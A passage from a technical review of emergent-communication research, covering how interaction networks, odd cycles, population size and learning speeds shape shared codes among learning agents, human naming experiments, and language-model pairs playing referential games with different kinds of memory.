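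The actual figure, 0.80, is probably higher because the agents were using 2.75 messages by then. A newcomer that invents its own messages can teach both partners the same meanings. It then fails only as a listener, which would raise the average to about 0.83.

The failure to recover also depends on the learning rule. By the time the newcomer arrives, the original agents have stopped exploring, and each of their habits has a running total of roughly 2,500, which a few hundred failures barely affect. Learners that kept exploring or gave more weight to recent rounds might repair the misunderstanding, but these experiments did not test that.

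Groups of three agents that all met one another started more slowly than pairs, with an average reward of 0.36 over the first 100 rounds, compared with 0.60 for pairs. But they nearly always developed one code, and when a fourth agent joined, their reward dipped to 0.82 and then recovered.

Adding a third agent to a pair made little difference when the other two played only with it, as the last row of the table shows. Kondylidis and colleagues also tried two groups of two agents, with each agent playing only with members of the other group. These agents earned the full reward, but about half the runs relied on successful misunderstandings. When all agents could play with each other, the reward fell to 0.68.

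Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared code requires at least three agents, each able to meet every other. They found the same pattern in a game with unequal payoffs and in one with three states and three actions. For a larger population, they suggest a team of three agents that play one another in every state. If all three always succeed, they share a code, and any other agent that always succeeds with one of them shares it too.

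### Why a cycle of three forces a single code

Kondylidis and colleagues infer their two conditions from simulations. The argument below, which is not theirs, uses only the payoffs and gives a more exact condition.

Take the matching game with four actions and four messages, and suppose that every speaker uses all four actions and every game succeeds. A speaker then needs a different message for each action, because a listener cannot respond in two ways to the same message. Four actions use up all four messages, so each message stands for exactly one action. A listener that always matches must pair messages and actions in the same way. For two agents that play each other in both roles, this gives two equations:

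agent 1's speaking code = agent 2's listening code

agent 2's speaking code = agent 1's listening code

Neither equation links an agent's speaking code to its own listening code. Now add a third agent that plays both of the others:

agent 1's speaking code = agent 2's listening code = agent 3's speaking code = agent 1's listening code

Agent 1 must therefore speak and listen in the same code. The same reasoning applies to the other two agents, so all three share one code.

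In larger networks, each link matches one agent's speaking code to the other's listening code, and vice versa. Along a path of links, the matching codes therefore alternate between speaking and listening. A cycle with an odd number of links starts at one agent's speaking code and ends at the same agent's listening code, so the two must be equal. Every agent connected to that cycle, directly or through others, must then use the same code for both speaking and listening.

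If a connected network has no odd cycle, its agents can be split into two groups so that every link joins agents from different groups. One group can then speak in code P and listen in code Q, while the other speaks in Q and listens in P, and every game succeeds. If a network has several unconnected parts, each part can have its own code. So when there are as many messages as actions and agents use every message, perfect play requires one common code if and only if the network is connected and contains an odd cycle.

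| Interaction network | Odd cycle | Is one code forced? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pair | No | No | Intent met 49% of the time |
| Three agents, two of whom never meet | No | No | Intent met 50% of the time |
| Two groups of two, playing only across groups | No, the only cycle has four links | No | About half the runs rely on misunderstandings |
| Three agents that all meet | Yes | Yes | Intent met 98% of the time |

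The argument also explains a result from Kondylidis and colleagues' experiment with four agents. Members of the same group used messages more similarly than members of different groups, although they had never played each other. Agents in the same group are two links apart, so perfect play requires them to use the same code. The alignment score was 0.86 within groups and 0.64 for all four agents. If the score for all four averages over every pair, the score between groups was about 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

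The condition that every agent can meet every other is therefore stronger than necessary. Five agents in a ring would also need a common code, even though some of them never meet, but six would not. Kondylidis and colleagues' team of three needs a common code because it contains an odd cycle.

Dubova and colleagues' results also fit this argument. Their ring of ten agents has an even number of links, and its agents spoke and listened in different codes. When all ten could meet, they developed nearly identical codes. The second result is weaker support because those agents also varied their actions less, and the argument holds only if agents use all four actions.

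The argument describes perfect play, but learners may settle for slightly less. If the agents in a ring with an odd number of links alternate between the two sides' habits, only one link has to fail. That ruins a third of all games with three agents but only one in fifteen with fifteen agents, so learners in a long odd ring have little reason to fix the problem.

### Agents that play themselves

An agent that plays a copy of itself has a link to itself, which is a cycle of length one. By the argument above, this link alone forces the agent to understand what it says.

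*From Grunts to Grammar* tests this in one of its grid games. Two agents each see the score of only one of two items, and they succeed if they pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At each step, an agent can send one of four symbols. The table shows success rates after training.

| Training | With another agent | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents that play only each other | 98.7% | 6.5% |
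| Two agents that also play themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents that play one another | 97.7% | 94.4% |

Having an agent play with a copy of itself tests much the same thing as Kondylidis and colleagues' measure of intent. The agents here are neural networks playing a larger game, so the result does not depend on a tiny game or on running totals.

The same study trained fifteen agents in a ring. Agents trained without self-play understood their neighbours' messages but not their own. An agent's messages could also be more like those of a distant agent than those of its direct partner, as would be expected if codes alternate around the ring and agents two links apart use similar codes. The ring's odd number of links creates some pressure to share one code, but as calculated above, this pressure is weak in so long a ring. Spare messages may have removed it entirely, since an agent can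 send a different chain of symbols for each situation.

Dubova and colleagues took their measures of codes from a separate 2020 paper by Dubova and Moskvichev on self-play, supervision and population size. In the network experiments, no agent could play itself. Supervised correction after failures made codes more alike in every network they tried, both between agents and between each agent's two roles. Split codes earn as much as shared ones in a ring of ten, so the correction must have influenced which of several equally good outcomes the agents reached.

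### What spare messages change

The argument fails with even one spare message. Suppose three agents all play one another, with two actions, A and B, and three messages.

| | Says for A | Says for B | Hears *w* | Hears *x* | Hears *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | *w* | *x* | A | A | B |
| **Agent 2** | *w* | *y* | A | B | B |
| **Agent 3** | *w* | *y* | A | B | B |

Every game succeeds even though Agent 1 says *x* for B but would respond to *x* with A, because neither of its partners ever says *x*. With enough messages, each agent could use entirely different words from everyone else, and its partners would learn them all. The only requirement is that two speakers with a common listener never use the same message for different things.

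Most experiments with neural networks allow far more messages than the agents need. In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (2023), Michel, Rita and colleagues used messages of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, giving about ten trillion possible messages. They arranged 20 agents in a ring. Each agent had a speaker network and a listener network, and trained with itself and its two neighbours. If messages had been scarce, training with themselves would have forced the agents into a common code. The agents played a referential game with either photographs or artificial objects that had four attributes. With standard training on photographs, listeners chose correctly 97% of the time with speakers they had trained with, but only 5% of the time with other speakers.

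For the first ten passes through the data, accuracy rose for every pair of agents, including pairs that never trained together. Then the agents began to specialize in their own partners, and accuracy with strangers fell.

### Do larger groups produce better codes?

Studies of people suggest that larger groups tend to develop simpler languages. *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of 2,000 languages, which found that larger communities tend to have simpler grammars. In a laboratory experiment, Limor Raviv and colleagues divided 150 people into groups of different sizes, and the larger groups invented simpler and more consistent languages.

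Early simulations gave mixed results. *To Populate is To Regulate* (2019) reports preliminary experiments in which codes from a population represented images better than codes from a single pair. In the same year, Graesser, Cho and Kiela found that communities began to share a code once they had at least three agents, which fits the argument about odd cycles. They found no link between community size and either success rate or how well members understood one another.

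Rita and colleagues tested the effect of population size by training groups of 2 to 20 speakers with an equal number of listeners, paired at random. They repeated each condition six times. Speakers described objects with four attributes, each with four possible values, and listeners had to reconstruct every attribute. The researchers measured how similar the speakers' messages were, how many synonyms the speakers used, how well the structure of messages reflected the structure of objects, and how well listeners handled new objects. None of these measures improved with population size, and all four correlated negatively with it, with coefficients between −0.14 and −0.52.

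Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, reached a similar conclusion with up to 100 agents and a harder task, in which the listener had to find the right picture among 1,024. They also used a stricter comparison. Training ten pairs as a population takes as much computation as training ten pairs separately and keeping the best, so the fair test is whether a population beats the best separate pair. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on new pictures.

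| Training | Celebrity faces | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.00 | 96.09 |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.73 | 97.55 |
| Ten pairs | 91.06 | 95.78 |
| Fifty pairs | 90.69 | 95.29 |
| Ten pairs, with imitation and voting | 92.19 | 96.95 |
| Fifty pairs, with imitation and voting | 93.13 | 96.85 |

Populations did slightly better than an average pair on faces and slightly worse on varied photographs. Fifty pairs did worse than ten on both.

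Imitation and voting helped more than size. In imitation, the most successful speaker in a small random sample was regularly chosen, and the others were trained to copy its messages. In voting, which was used only after training, the listeners pooled their estimates to choose one picture. Neither shows that a larger group develops a better code through play alone, because voting leaves the code unchanged and imitation directly trains speakers to be alike. Even with both, populations did not beat the best single pair on varied photographs, though Chaabouni and colleagues suspect that this pair had over-specialized, since it did worst when they added noise to the pictures.

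### Why size alone does so little

Michel and colleagues explain the negative results mathematically. In standard training, a listener learns from every speaker it meets. If it learns perfectly, its response to a message depends on how often its speakers, taken together, send that message for each object. When every speaker meets every listener, all the listeners respond the same way. The speakers as a group then have the same goal as a single speaker, which is to be understood by a listener that already knows their habits, and this goal doesn't depend on the number of agents.

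A group of this kind is in effect one speaker with many synonyms. The speakers have no reason to agree on a message for each object as long as they avoid using the same message for two objects, which is easy with ten trillion messages available.

Michel and colleagues' remedy is to train each agent's listener only on messages from that agent's own speaker, a method they call partitioning. Each speaker still learns from its success with other agents' listeners. Since those listeners no longer adapt to it, it can be understood only by speaking as their own speakers do. The table shows the accuracy of the 20 agents in the ring.

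| | Photographs, standard | Photographs, partitioned | Artificial objects, standard | Artificial objects, partitioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners from training | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| New partners | 5.4% | 96.2% | 7.8% | 40.4% |

Partitioning nearly solved the problem for photographs, but with artificial objects agents still failed with new partners more than half the time. The speakers' messages also remained fairly different. For photographs, the similarity between neighbours' messages rose only from 0.28 to 0.40, where 1 means identical.

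With partitioning, group size mattered. In groups where everyone could meet, 20 agents developed clearly more structured codes than five, while under standard training groups of three and 20 were about equal. The benefit shrank when listeners trained with other speakers even a tenth as often as in standard training.

Rita and colleagues had limited how far listeners adapt in another way, by giving each agent its own probability of learning from a game, so that some learned faster than others. With two speakers and two listeners, fast speakers and slow listeners produced nearly identical codes with few synonyms, and listeners understood almost all new objects. Fast listeners and slow speakers had the opposite effect.

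A fast listener soon learns whatever code its speaker uses, so any unambiguous code earns the full reward and the speaker gains nothing by improving it. A slow listener hardly changes between speaker updates, so each speaker has to find the few messages that the listener already understands best. Two speakers with the same listener tend to find the same ones.

When Rita and colleagues drew each agent's learning speed at random, larger populations did better. Increasing the number of speakers from 2 to 20 raised the similarity between speakers from a low value to almost the maximum and made synonyms rare. Codes also became 22% more structured on average, though listeners did not get better at handling new objects. Results varied much less from run to run, and the standard deviation of the similarity between speakers fell to a tenth. One reason may be that a larger group is more likely to include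 a very slow listener, to which all the speakers must adjust.

These populations still did worse than the best group of two speakers and two listeners with well-chosen learning speeds. Size helped because it made an extreme mix of speeds more likely, but setting the speeds directly worked better. The researchers also note that it is unclear what a network's learning speed corresponds to in people.

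A simpler way to get a shared code is to have every agent both speak and listen. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, where such agents learn separately, messages became much more alike when a fully connected population grew from two agents to three, but further growth added little. Almost every agent in a group of three or more could also understand its own messages. Kim and Oh (2021) had found that larger populations made messages less alike. *From Grunts to Grammar* suggests that this was because that study used centralized training and had each agent only speak or only listen, so listeners could learn every speaker's language.

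## Does it matter who talks to whom?

Group size has little effect on its own, but which agents can interact may determine whether a population ends up with one code or several. Dubova and colleagues tested this by varying only the interaction network in a population of ten agents.

### Three experiments with ten agents

The first experiment compares four networks.

| Network | Links | Partners per agent |
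|---|---|---|
| Ring | Each agent meets its two neighbours | 2 |
| Small-world | A ring plus a few links between agents that are not neighbours | 2.2 on average |
| Random | Each possible link exists with probability 0.2 | About 2 on average |
| Fully connected | Everyone meets everyone | 9 |

The small-world network is nearly a ring. Its ten agents average 2.2 partners each, which gives eleven links, so it typically has one long-range link in addition to the ring's ten.

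Dubova and colleagues ran each network at ten rates of supervised correction, from 0 to 90% of failures, and repeated each combination ten times.

| | Ring and small-world | Random | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Highest | In between | Lowest |
| Codes of different agents | Different | Almost identical | Almost identical |
| An agent's speaking and listening codes | Different | Almost identical | Almost identical |
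| Variety of actions | Greater | Smaller | Smaller |

The ring also earned the highest reward of the four. Correction after failures, which made codes more alike, had no effect on consistency.

Dubova and colleagues suspected that the number of partners affected consistency and that links between distant agents affected how widely a code spread. To test the first idea, they raised the probability of each link in random networks from 0.2 to 0.9. Agents with more partners were less consistent, both as speakers and as listeners. Consistency stopped falling at about five partners, where it was as low as in the fully connected network.

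To test the effect of distant links, Dubova and colleagues started from a ring and added links between agents that were not neighbours, with a probability between 0 and 0.9. As these links became more common, different agents' codes became more alike, and each agent's speaking code became more like its own listening code. Agents also became more similar in how often they used each message. Dubova and colleagues conclude that local networks produce "dialects", and that long-range links move a population towards one code.

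### Why did the ring earn the most?

Dubova and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of the ring. In one, its agents learned to vary their actions, as the penalty requires, while "failing to coordinate using the communication channel". In the other, the same agents developed many local codes, but agents with working local codes are coordinating through the channel.

The account with local codes fits the measurements better. Because a ring of ten has an even number of agents, half of them, alternating around the ring, can speak in code P and listen in Q while their neighbours do the reverse, and every game succeeds. If P and Q give a different action for every message, consistency and divergence within each agent are both 1, the maximum. Of the 45 possible pairs of agents, 25 have one agent from each half, so the average divergence between agents is 25/45, or 0.56. This population would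 communicate perfectly and show the pattern that Dubova and colleagues found in the ring, with a high reward, high consistency and codes that differ.

Dubova and colleagues' measure of divergence between agents cannot detect this kind of success, because it compares speakers with speakers and listeners with listeners. The fit between one agent's speaking code and its neighbour's listening code is what matters in play, but they do not report it. Even a good fit would not rule out that neighbours match by following their histories instead of the messages.

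The total reward is also hard to interpret because it combines the reward for matching with the action penalty. If a match is worth 1, a pair that always matches but chooses A 55% of the time loses 0.30 for each A, so each agent averages about 0.84 per round. A pair that matches in only 85% of rounds but uses all four actions equally averages about 0.85. Agents in the ring varied their actions more than those in the fully connected network, so some of their advantage may have come from smaller penalties.

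Agents in the fully connected network had almost identical codes, but they were also the least consistent, and they varied their actions less than agents in the ring. If agents partly ignore messages and favour the same action, their codes will look alike because of that shared habit. The fully connected agents may have shared a good code but used it inconsistently, or they may have had a weak code and mostly favoured the same action regardless of the message.

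Dubova and colleagues explain the low consistency by saying that an agent with more partners has more to adapt to. The link between messages and habits suggests a possible mechanism. Early in training, a listener with nine partners may hear *y* used for all four actions, so it learns little from *y* and is more likely to succeed by repeating a favourite action. A listener with two partners has fewer meanings to reconcile.

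Agents with many partners may also have needed more games to learn. Each agent plays about 24,000 games, or 12,000 with each neighbour in a ring but only about 2,700 with each partner in the fully connected network. Graesser and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. In their game, agents in fully connected groups of two to ten each needed roughly the same number of plays, between 150,000 and 200,000, to reach 75% success. But those agents were larger neural networks learning a different task, so too little practice could still explain the result here.

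### Random networks that fall into pieces

The result for random networks is the hardest to explain. With a link probability of 0.2, each of the ten agents has a 0.8⁹, or about 13%, chance of having nobody to play with. All ten would form a single connected network only about 22% of the time.

(Dubova and colleagues report an average of 2 partners with a variance of 1.6. Those are the values for ten possible partners. With nine, they would be 1.8 and 1.44, so the reported numbers probably come from a formula and not from the networks themselves.)

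Groups that never meet can agree on a code only by chance. If two separate groups each develop a perfect code for four actions, the codes will be identical one time in 24. On average, they will agree on one message in four, which gives a divergence of 0.75. Yet Dubova and colleagues report almost uniform codes in random networks.

Several things could explain this. The researchers may have discarded networks that were not connected, though they do not mention doing so or explain what happened when the program picked an agent with no partner. The agents may have shared a habit, since they varied their actions less than agents in the ring. They may also have started from similar neural network weights, which would bias separate groups towards the same communication code. The experiment's source code is public, so someone could check the first and last explanations directly and rerun the experiment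 to test the second.

The second experiment has the same problem. Raising the link probability from 0.2 to 0.9 was meant to change little besides the number of partners, but it also joins a disconnected network into one. At a probability of 0.5, an agent has no partners only about 0.2% of the time, so the fall in consistency between 0.2 and 0.5 could come from agents having more partners or from the network becoming connected.

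### Long links or odd cycles?

The third experiment avoids this problem because a ring stays connected when it gains links. Its result is the most reliable of the three, but it also has more than one possible explanation.

On a ring of ten agents, linking two that are an even number of steps apart creates an odd cycle, which makes split codes impossible in perfect play. Of the 35 pairs that are not neighbours, 20 are an even number of steps apart, so one random long-range link creates an odd cycle 57% of the time, and four do so about 97% of the time. More long-range links would thus make codes more alike even if distance had no effect of its own.

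The two explanations predict different results in a population of two teams of five, where each agent can play everyone on the other team and nobody on its own. No agent is more than two links from any other, and each has five partners, but the network has no odd cycle. If short distances are enough to produce a shared code, all ten agents should share one. If odd cycles are needed, about half the runs should end with agents that speak in one code and listen in another, as happened when Kondylidis and colleagues tested two teams of two. A ring of nine agents would also test this, though a single failed link would be enough for them to keep split codes.

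In all these experiments, the researcher chooses the network. In *Reinforcement Learning in Social Networks*, Kious and Tarrès (2016) study agents that choose their own partners. Each agent picks a neighbour with a probability proportional to their past successes together, and two agents communicate only if they pick each other. They proved that, as long as nobody drops out of the conversation, the stable outcomes are star-shaped groups, in which one central agent talks to several others who talk only to it. A star has no cycles, so if agents in a matching game sorted themselves this way, nothing in the payoffs would make them speak and listen in the same code.

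### People choosing a name

Dubova and colleagues took their idea from an experiment on people. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited volunteers online to name a face, which stayed the same throughout. In each round, the program paired people who were linked and gave them 20 seconds to type a name. If the names matched, each person earned $0.50. If not, each lost $0.25, unless they had no earnings to lose. Both then saw what the other had typed, and the program paired each of them with someone else. Nobody knew how many people were playing or who their partner was.

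Centola and Baronchelli used three networks. In the spatial network, people were arranged in a ring, and each could meet the two nearest people on either side. In the random network, each person had four partners chosen at random. In the third, anyone could meet anyone. Groups of 24 played for about 25 rounds, groups of 48 for about 30, and one group of 96 for 40.

| Network | Partners per person | Share using the most popular name at the end |
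|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 4 | 30% |
| Random | 4 | 33% |
| Full mixing | Everyone else | 96% |

People in the spatial network coordinated quickly at first, and some groups matched half the time by round 4. Neighbourhoods then settled on different names, and people on the borders kept failing to match. Success never rose above 75%. The same happened in random networks. With full mixing, people failed more at first because they rarely met the same partner twice, and no neighbourhood could settle on its own name. By round 12, more than 60% of the group was using one name, and by round 22 everyone was.

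The result did not depend on a few obvious names. In every trial where people could type anything, they proposed more names than there were players. The pattern was the same when people had to choose from a list of ten names in random order. The weak point is that Centola and Baronchelli ran only three trials with random networks.

Dubova and colleagues call their own first experiment a partial replication. The table shows why it is only partial.

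| Network | People | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixing | One name | One code |
| Ring or spatial | Several local names | Local codes |
| Random | Several local names | One code |

The games differ more than this table suggests. In the naming experiment, two people act at the same time, without exchanging messages, and earn money for choosing the same thing, so it is a matching game with a very large number of actions. A group in which everyone always types "Sophia" has succeeded, whereas in Dubova and colleagues' game a group in which everyone always chooses A has found the degenerate solution. The agents in that game had to agree on how to use messages, which is harder than agreeing on a single name.

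People in the naming experiment also have no separate speaking and listening roles, so the experiment cannot test the finding that local networks produce agents with one code for speaking and another for listening.

People also saw their partner's choice after every failure, which resembles supervised correction. The fairest comparison is therefore with the agents that received the most correction. Correction made the agents' codes more alike in every network.

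The studies also differ in group size. Centola and Baronchelli also tried groups of 12, and the network made no visible difference. Their model had predicted that it would do so only in groups of at least 24. Dubova and colleagues found large differences between networks of ten agents, perhaps because two partners out of nine is a sparser network than four out of eleven.

### How simple learners reach agreement

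Centola and Baronchelli based their predictions on the naming game, a model in which each agent keeps a list of words for one object.

1. The speaker picks a word at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the listener's list contains the word, the game succeeds and both agents delete every other word.
3. If not, the listener adds the word to its list.

When any agent can talk to any other, many words circulate at first. Once one word becomes slightly more common than the rest, it succeeds more often, and after each success both agents delete all other words from their lists. The lead grows until the other words disappear.

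On a line or ring, neighbours meet repeatedly and quickly agree, so the population divides into stretches that each use one word. Agents at the borders keep switching words, and a stretch disappears only when its borders happen to drift together, so consensus is slow. In a population of N agents, the number of games per agent needed for consensus grows as N² on a line or ring, but only as √N with full mixing, where any two agents can meet. Making the population four times larger therefore multiplies that number by sixteen on a line or ring and by two with full mixing.

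When long-range links are added to a ring, neighbours still agree early, and the links later carry words between distant parts of the ring. Consensus therefore takes about as long as with full mixing. Random networks behave similarly, so the model predicts that the people in random networks would have reached one name if they had kept playing.

This could explain the mismatch in the table. Dubova and colleagues' agents played about 24,000 games each, while the people in random networks played about 30, so the people may have been at an early stage of a process that the agents had completed. But that explanation requires a connected network, and it makes the ring harder to understand. In a naming game, a ring of ten would also eventually settle on one word, and the N² rule suggests that this would take only hundreds of games per agent. Neural networks learn much more slowly than agents that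 delete rival words after one success, so 24,000 games may not be enough. But more games might not help. Agents in the naming game use one list for both roles, so they cannot develop the alternating codes that suit a ring of ten. Neural agents can earn the full reward with such codes, so they have no incentive to change them.

If so, dialects have different causes in the two cases. In the naming game they only delay consensus, while among the neural agents they may be permanent.

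### Pairs with a costly alphabet

Dubova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people had to build a code from nothing. *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game* (Selten and Warglien, 2007) put 152 people into fixed pairs for at least 60 rounds. Each person saw the same list of figures, such as a circle with a cross inside, and had to assign each one a string of letters. In each round, the program picked a sender and a figure. If both people had given that figure the same string, each earned 10 units of the experiment's currency. The sender paid for every letter, usually two or three units each, so shorter messages left the sender with more.

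| Letters available | Pairs that reached a common code |
|---|---|
| Two, later three | 5 of 19 |
| A larger set, which grew with the figures | 28 of 57 |

Even with enough letters, about half the pairs failed. Pairs did better when one person led and the other followed. If both respond to a failure by switching to the other's string, they swap strings and fail again, but if only one switches, they agree. Learning agents that adjust at the same time have the same difficulty, and Rita and colleagues found that giving speakers and listeners different learning speeds helps.

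Some pairs developed a simple grammar, with one letter for the shape and another for what was inside it. When the same figures kept reappearing, arbitrary strings often worked as well as a grammar or better. In one version, 36 new combinations of shape, insert and colour appeared once each. Only 5 of 17 pairs in that version had a grammar, but they earned 635 units on average, compared with 211 for the others.

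This experiment shows little about networks, because people kept the same partner for a whole session and changed partners at most once. Its rules also prevent two people from succeeding with different codes, as learning agents sometimes do, because both must assign the same string to the figure and each has a single list for sending and receiving. It does show that two people with a common interest can fail to agree on a code in 60 rounds, even when they already know what a language is.

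### When two communities meet

Graesser and colleagues studied contact between communities that already had their own codes. They trained two fully connected communities separately on their picture-caption game, then let some members of each play with members of the other. These "bridge" agents were the first to understand the other community. The rest soon caught up, although they had never played with anyone from it.

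The table shows success between communities of ten members each after 200,000 plays. An agent that guesses is right about 10% of the time.

| Chance that two members of different communities have a link | Success between communities |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42.1% |
| 15% | 51.1% |
| 20% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 66.3% |

In all five cases, games between communities were twice as common as games within them, and only the number of agents sharing those games changed. The same amount of contact therefore worked better when more agents took part, up to about 20%. The amount of contact also mattered. With links at 20% but games between communities only half as common as games within them, success fell to 52.4%.

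When one community was clearly larger, its code replaced the other community's code. When the two were about equal, a new code formed that resembled both. Graesser and colleagues compare it to a creole, a language that develops from contact between other languages and often has a simpler grammar. Their evidence that the new code was simpler is that speakers became more predictable. This shows less variation, but not necessarily a change in structure. More training could have caused some of the increase in predictability, but the increase was smaller when the communities were unequal, which suggests that contact contributed.

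Among people, the larger group's convention does not always win. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2021), people first settled on a convention, and a minority then promoted a different one. Once the minority reached a critical size, it consistently overturned the established convention. This result may differ from that of Graesser and colleagues because of who adapts. Their smaller community kept learning and gained by adjusting to the partners it met most often, whereas a minority that holds to its own convention leaves everyone else to adjust.

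Graesser and colleagues also linked five communities of five agents in a chain, so that each could play only with the communities next to it. Adjacent communities understood each other almost as well as they understood themselves, but the communities at the two ends understood each other little better than chance. This resembles a dialect continuum, such as the chain of Nordic languages, where people understand their neighbours but not speakers far away. Doubling the middle community to ten agents drew the three central communities closer together and pushed the ends further apart. When every community could play with every other, the continuum disappeared.

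The dialects in Graesser and colleagues' chain came from communities that had already developed separate codes in isolation, and the chain limited how far those codes could merge. In Dubova and colleagues' ring, codes differed without any prior isolation. Both results suggest that sparse links preserve differences between codes, but only the ring result suggests that they also create them.

### Partners that people recognise

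Players in the naming experiment and in Dubova and colleagues' game don't know whom they are playing with. In conversation, people usually do, and they use that knowledge. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, describe an established finding. A speaker identifying an abstract figure to a listener may first call it "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", and a few rounds later just "martini". When a new listener arrives, the speaker goes back to a long description.

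Hawkins and colleagues compare three kinds of learner. One updates a single code after every game, whoever the partner is, as Dubova and colleagues' agents do. Such a learner would go on saying "martini" to the newcomer. Another learns a separate code for each partner and starts from nothing every time, so a group of such learners would never develop a common code. The third, which Hawkins and colleagues propose, learns about each partner and about the community together. Its beliefs after hearing a partner speak follow this rule:

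P(partner's code, community's habits | speech) ∝ P(speech | partner's code) × P(partner's code | community's habits) × P(community's habits)

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible code explains what the partner said. The second measures how likely a member of this community would be to use that code, and the third is what the learner already believed about the community. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

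A simplified calculation shows how a learner can infer a community's convention from individual partners. Suppose a word could mean one of two figures and the learner doesn't know how common each meaning is. It then assigns a probability of 1/2 to the next person using the first meaning. If one partner uses that meaning, the probability rises to 2/3. It rises to 3/4 after two such partners and 4/5 after three. One partner's habit might be peculiar to that person, but a habit shared by several partners suggests a general rule.

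To test this, Hawkins and colleagues divided 92 people into 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn, in blocks of 16 trials. Partners could see each other's avatars. One typed descriptions of four abstract figures to the other, and they swapped roles after each pass through the figures.

People shortened their descriptions with each partner, lengthened them when the partner changed, and began with shorter descriptions for each new partner than for the one before. People who were not currently playing together also came to use more of the same words. If people learned one code for everyone, that would explain the growing agreement but not the return to longer descriptions. In the simulations, agreement for learners with one code also fell from 99% with their first partner to 85% with their second, a drop that people did not show.

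Practice could explain part of this, because people may get better at describing the figures whoever is listening. Hawkins and colleagues reply that different groups settled on different short descriptions, which practice alone would not produce. Their groups were very small and fully connected, so the experiment does not show whether people in a ring would keep separate habits for each neighbour.

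### The same pattern from different learners

Dubova and colleagues argue that their results suggest a simple reinforcement learner "can capture core regularities found in human convergence on linguistic conventions". The match is limited to rings and full mixing. Agents in the naming game also form local groups in a ring and reach consensus with full mixing, though they have no neural network, no estimates of reward and no penalty. Because such different learners produce the same pattern, it is better evidence about the effect of who talks to whom than about how people learn.

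The time a population takes to reach consensus can distinguish learning rules that produce the same result. Agents that copy the last word they heard also reach consensus with full mixing, but the time grows in proportion to N, and a leading word can easily lose its lead. In the naming game, the time grows as √N, and a lead tends to grow. Centola and Baronchelli's group of 96 agreed on a name in about as much time as their groups of 24, which favours the naming game over copying, although this evidence comes from a single large group.

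Individual choices provide a closer test. Centola and Baronchelli found that 95% of the names people typed were on the list that an agent in the naming game would have had after the same history. The test is demanding just after a success, when the list has only one name, and easy after several failures, when it has many. Centola and Baronchelli take the result to mean that recent successes guided people more than their whole history did. Deep Q-learning instead trains on samples from a store of past games and changes its estimates a little at a time. Dubova and colleagues did not compare their agents' choices with people's round by round.

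Some of the resemblance may also come from the design of the experiments. People who cannot recognise their partners have to use the same habit with everyone, as Dubova and colleagues' agents do. Hawkins and colleagues' participants could recognise their partners and behaved differently. Giving each agent a label for its current partner would test how much this matters. In a ring, each agent could then learn a separate code for each of its two neighbours without any game failing.

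## Do language models invent shared codes in these games?

All the learners so far began without a language. Researchers have also had language models play these games. A language model is a large neural network trained on a huge collection of text, so it has already learned English and much about games before the first round.

### Learning from a written record

The researcher's program writes the rules and a record of recent rounds into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model responds with its next move. The program updates the record after each round. The model's weights never change, so it adapts only by reading the updated record. Researchers call this in-context learning. An urn keeps a trace of every success, but a round that drops out of the record no longer affects a language model unless the model has made a note of it.

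Two players that run on the same model differ only in their roles and prompts. Unlike urn learners, they can also reason about the rules before they play.

### Eight objects and five kinds of memory

In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman et al., 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, play a referential game for 200 rounds. Each of the game's eight objects is red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. In each round, both players see the same four objects, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker sends a short string of letters, and the listener picks an object. A random guess is right 25% of the time. Both players then learn what the target was.

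Every player sees the last 20 rounds. The researchers compared five kinds of memory, four of which add something to this record. The table gives accuracy in the last 50 rounds of games with 27 possible messages, averaged over three runs.

| Memory | Addition to the last 20 rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | Nothing | 66.0% |
| Private notebook | Up to 150 words, which the player rewrites every round | 65.3% |
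| Shared board | A table of successful messages, which the program compiles for both players | 82.7% |
| Private list | Ten entries, of which the player can add or edit one per round | 52.7% |
| Private list and note | The same list, plus a line for general rules | 46.0% |

The shared board did best, but it removes much of the difficulty because the program shows both players which messages have worked. The private lists did worst because old and contradictory entries piled up. The note for general rules didn't help because the models filled it with reminders that repeated their instructions.

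The notebook made no difference when there were 27 possible three-letter messages, but it helped when the researchers changed that number.

| Possible messages | Runs | Private notebook | Record only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 25 | 3 | 86.7% | 74.7% |
| 64 | 3 | 76.0% | 58.0% |

The result with 25 two-letter messages, 0.867 on a scale from 0 to 1, was the most consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.023 across runs. A notebook helps because it can preserve a message's meaning after the rounds that established it have dropped out of the record. Each object is the target about once in eight rounds, so a 20-round record holds only two or three examples of each. With 64 messages, doubling the record to 40 rounds did not help players without a notebook, while a pair with notebooks and a record of only ten rounds reached 94%. Each of these 64-message results comes from a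 single run.

With exactly as many messages as objects, every run ended either above 65% or below 57%. A perfect code must use each message for exactly one object, so a pair can get stuck in partial pooling, as more than half of Barrett's urn learners did in the game with eight states. Spare messages make it easier to escape. Eight runs are too few to be sure that the outcomes form two separate groups, but the average was clearly lower than with 25 messages.

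### Success with a poor code

The listener chooses among only four objects, so a pair can do well with an ambiguous code. Suppose the speaker's messages give colour and shape but never size. Each message then fits two objects. The target's twin is among the other three candidates with probability 3/7, and when it is, the listener has to guess between the two:

1 − 3/7 × 1/2 = 11/14, or about 79%

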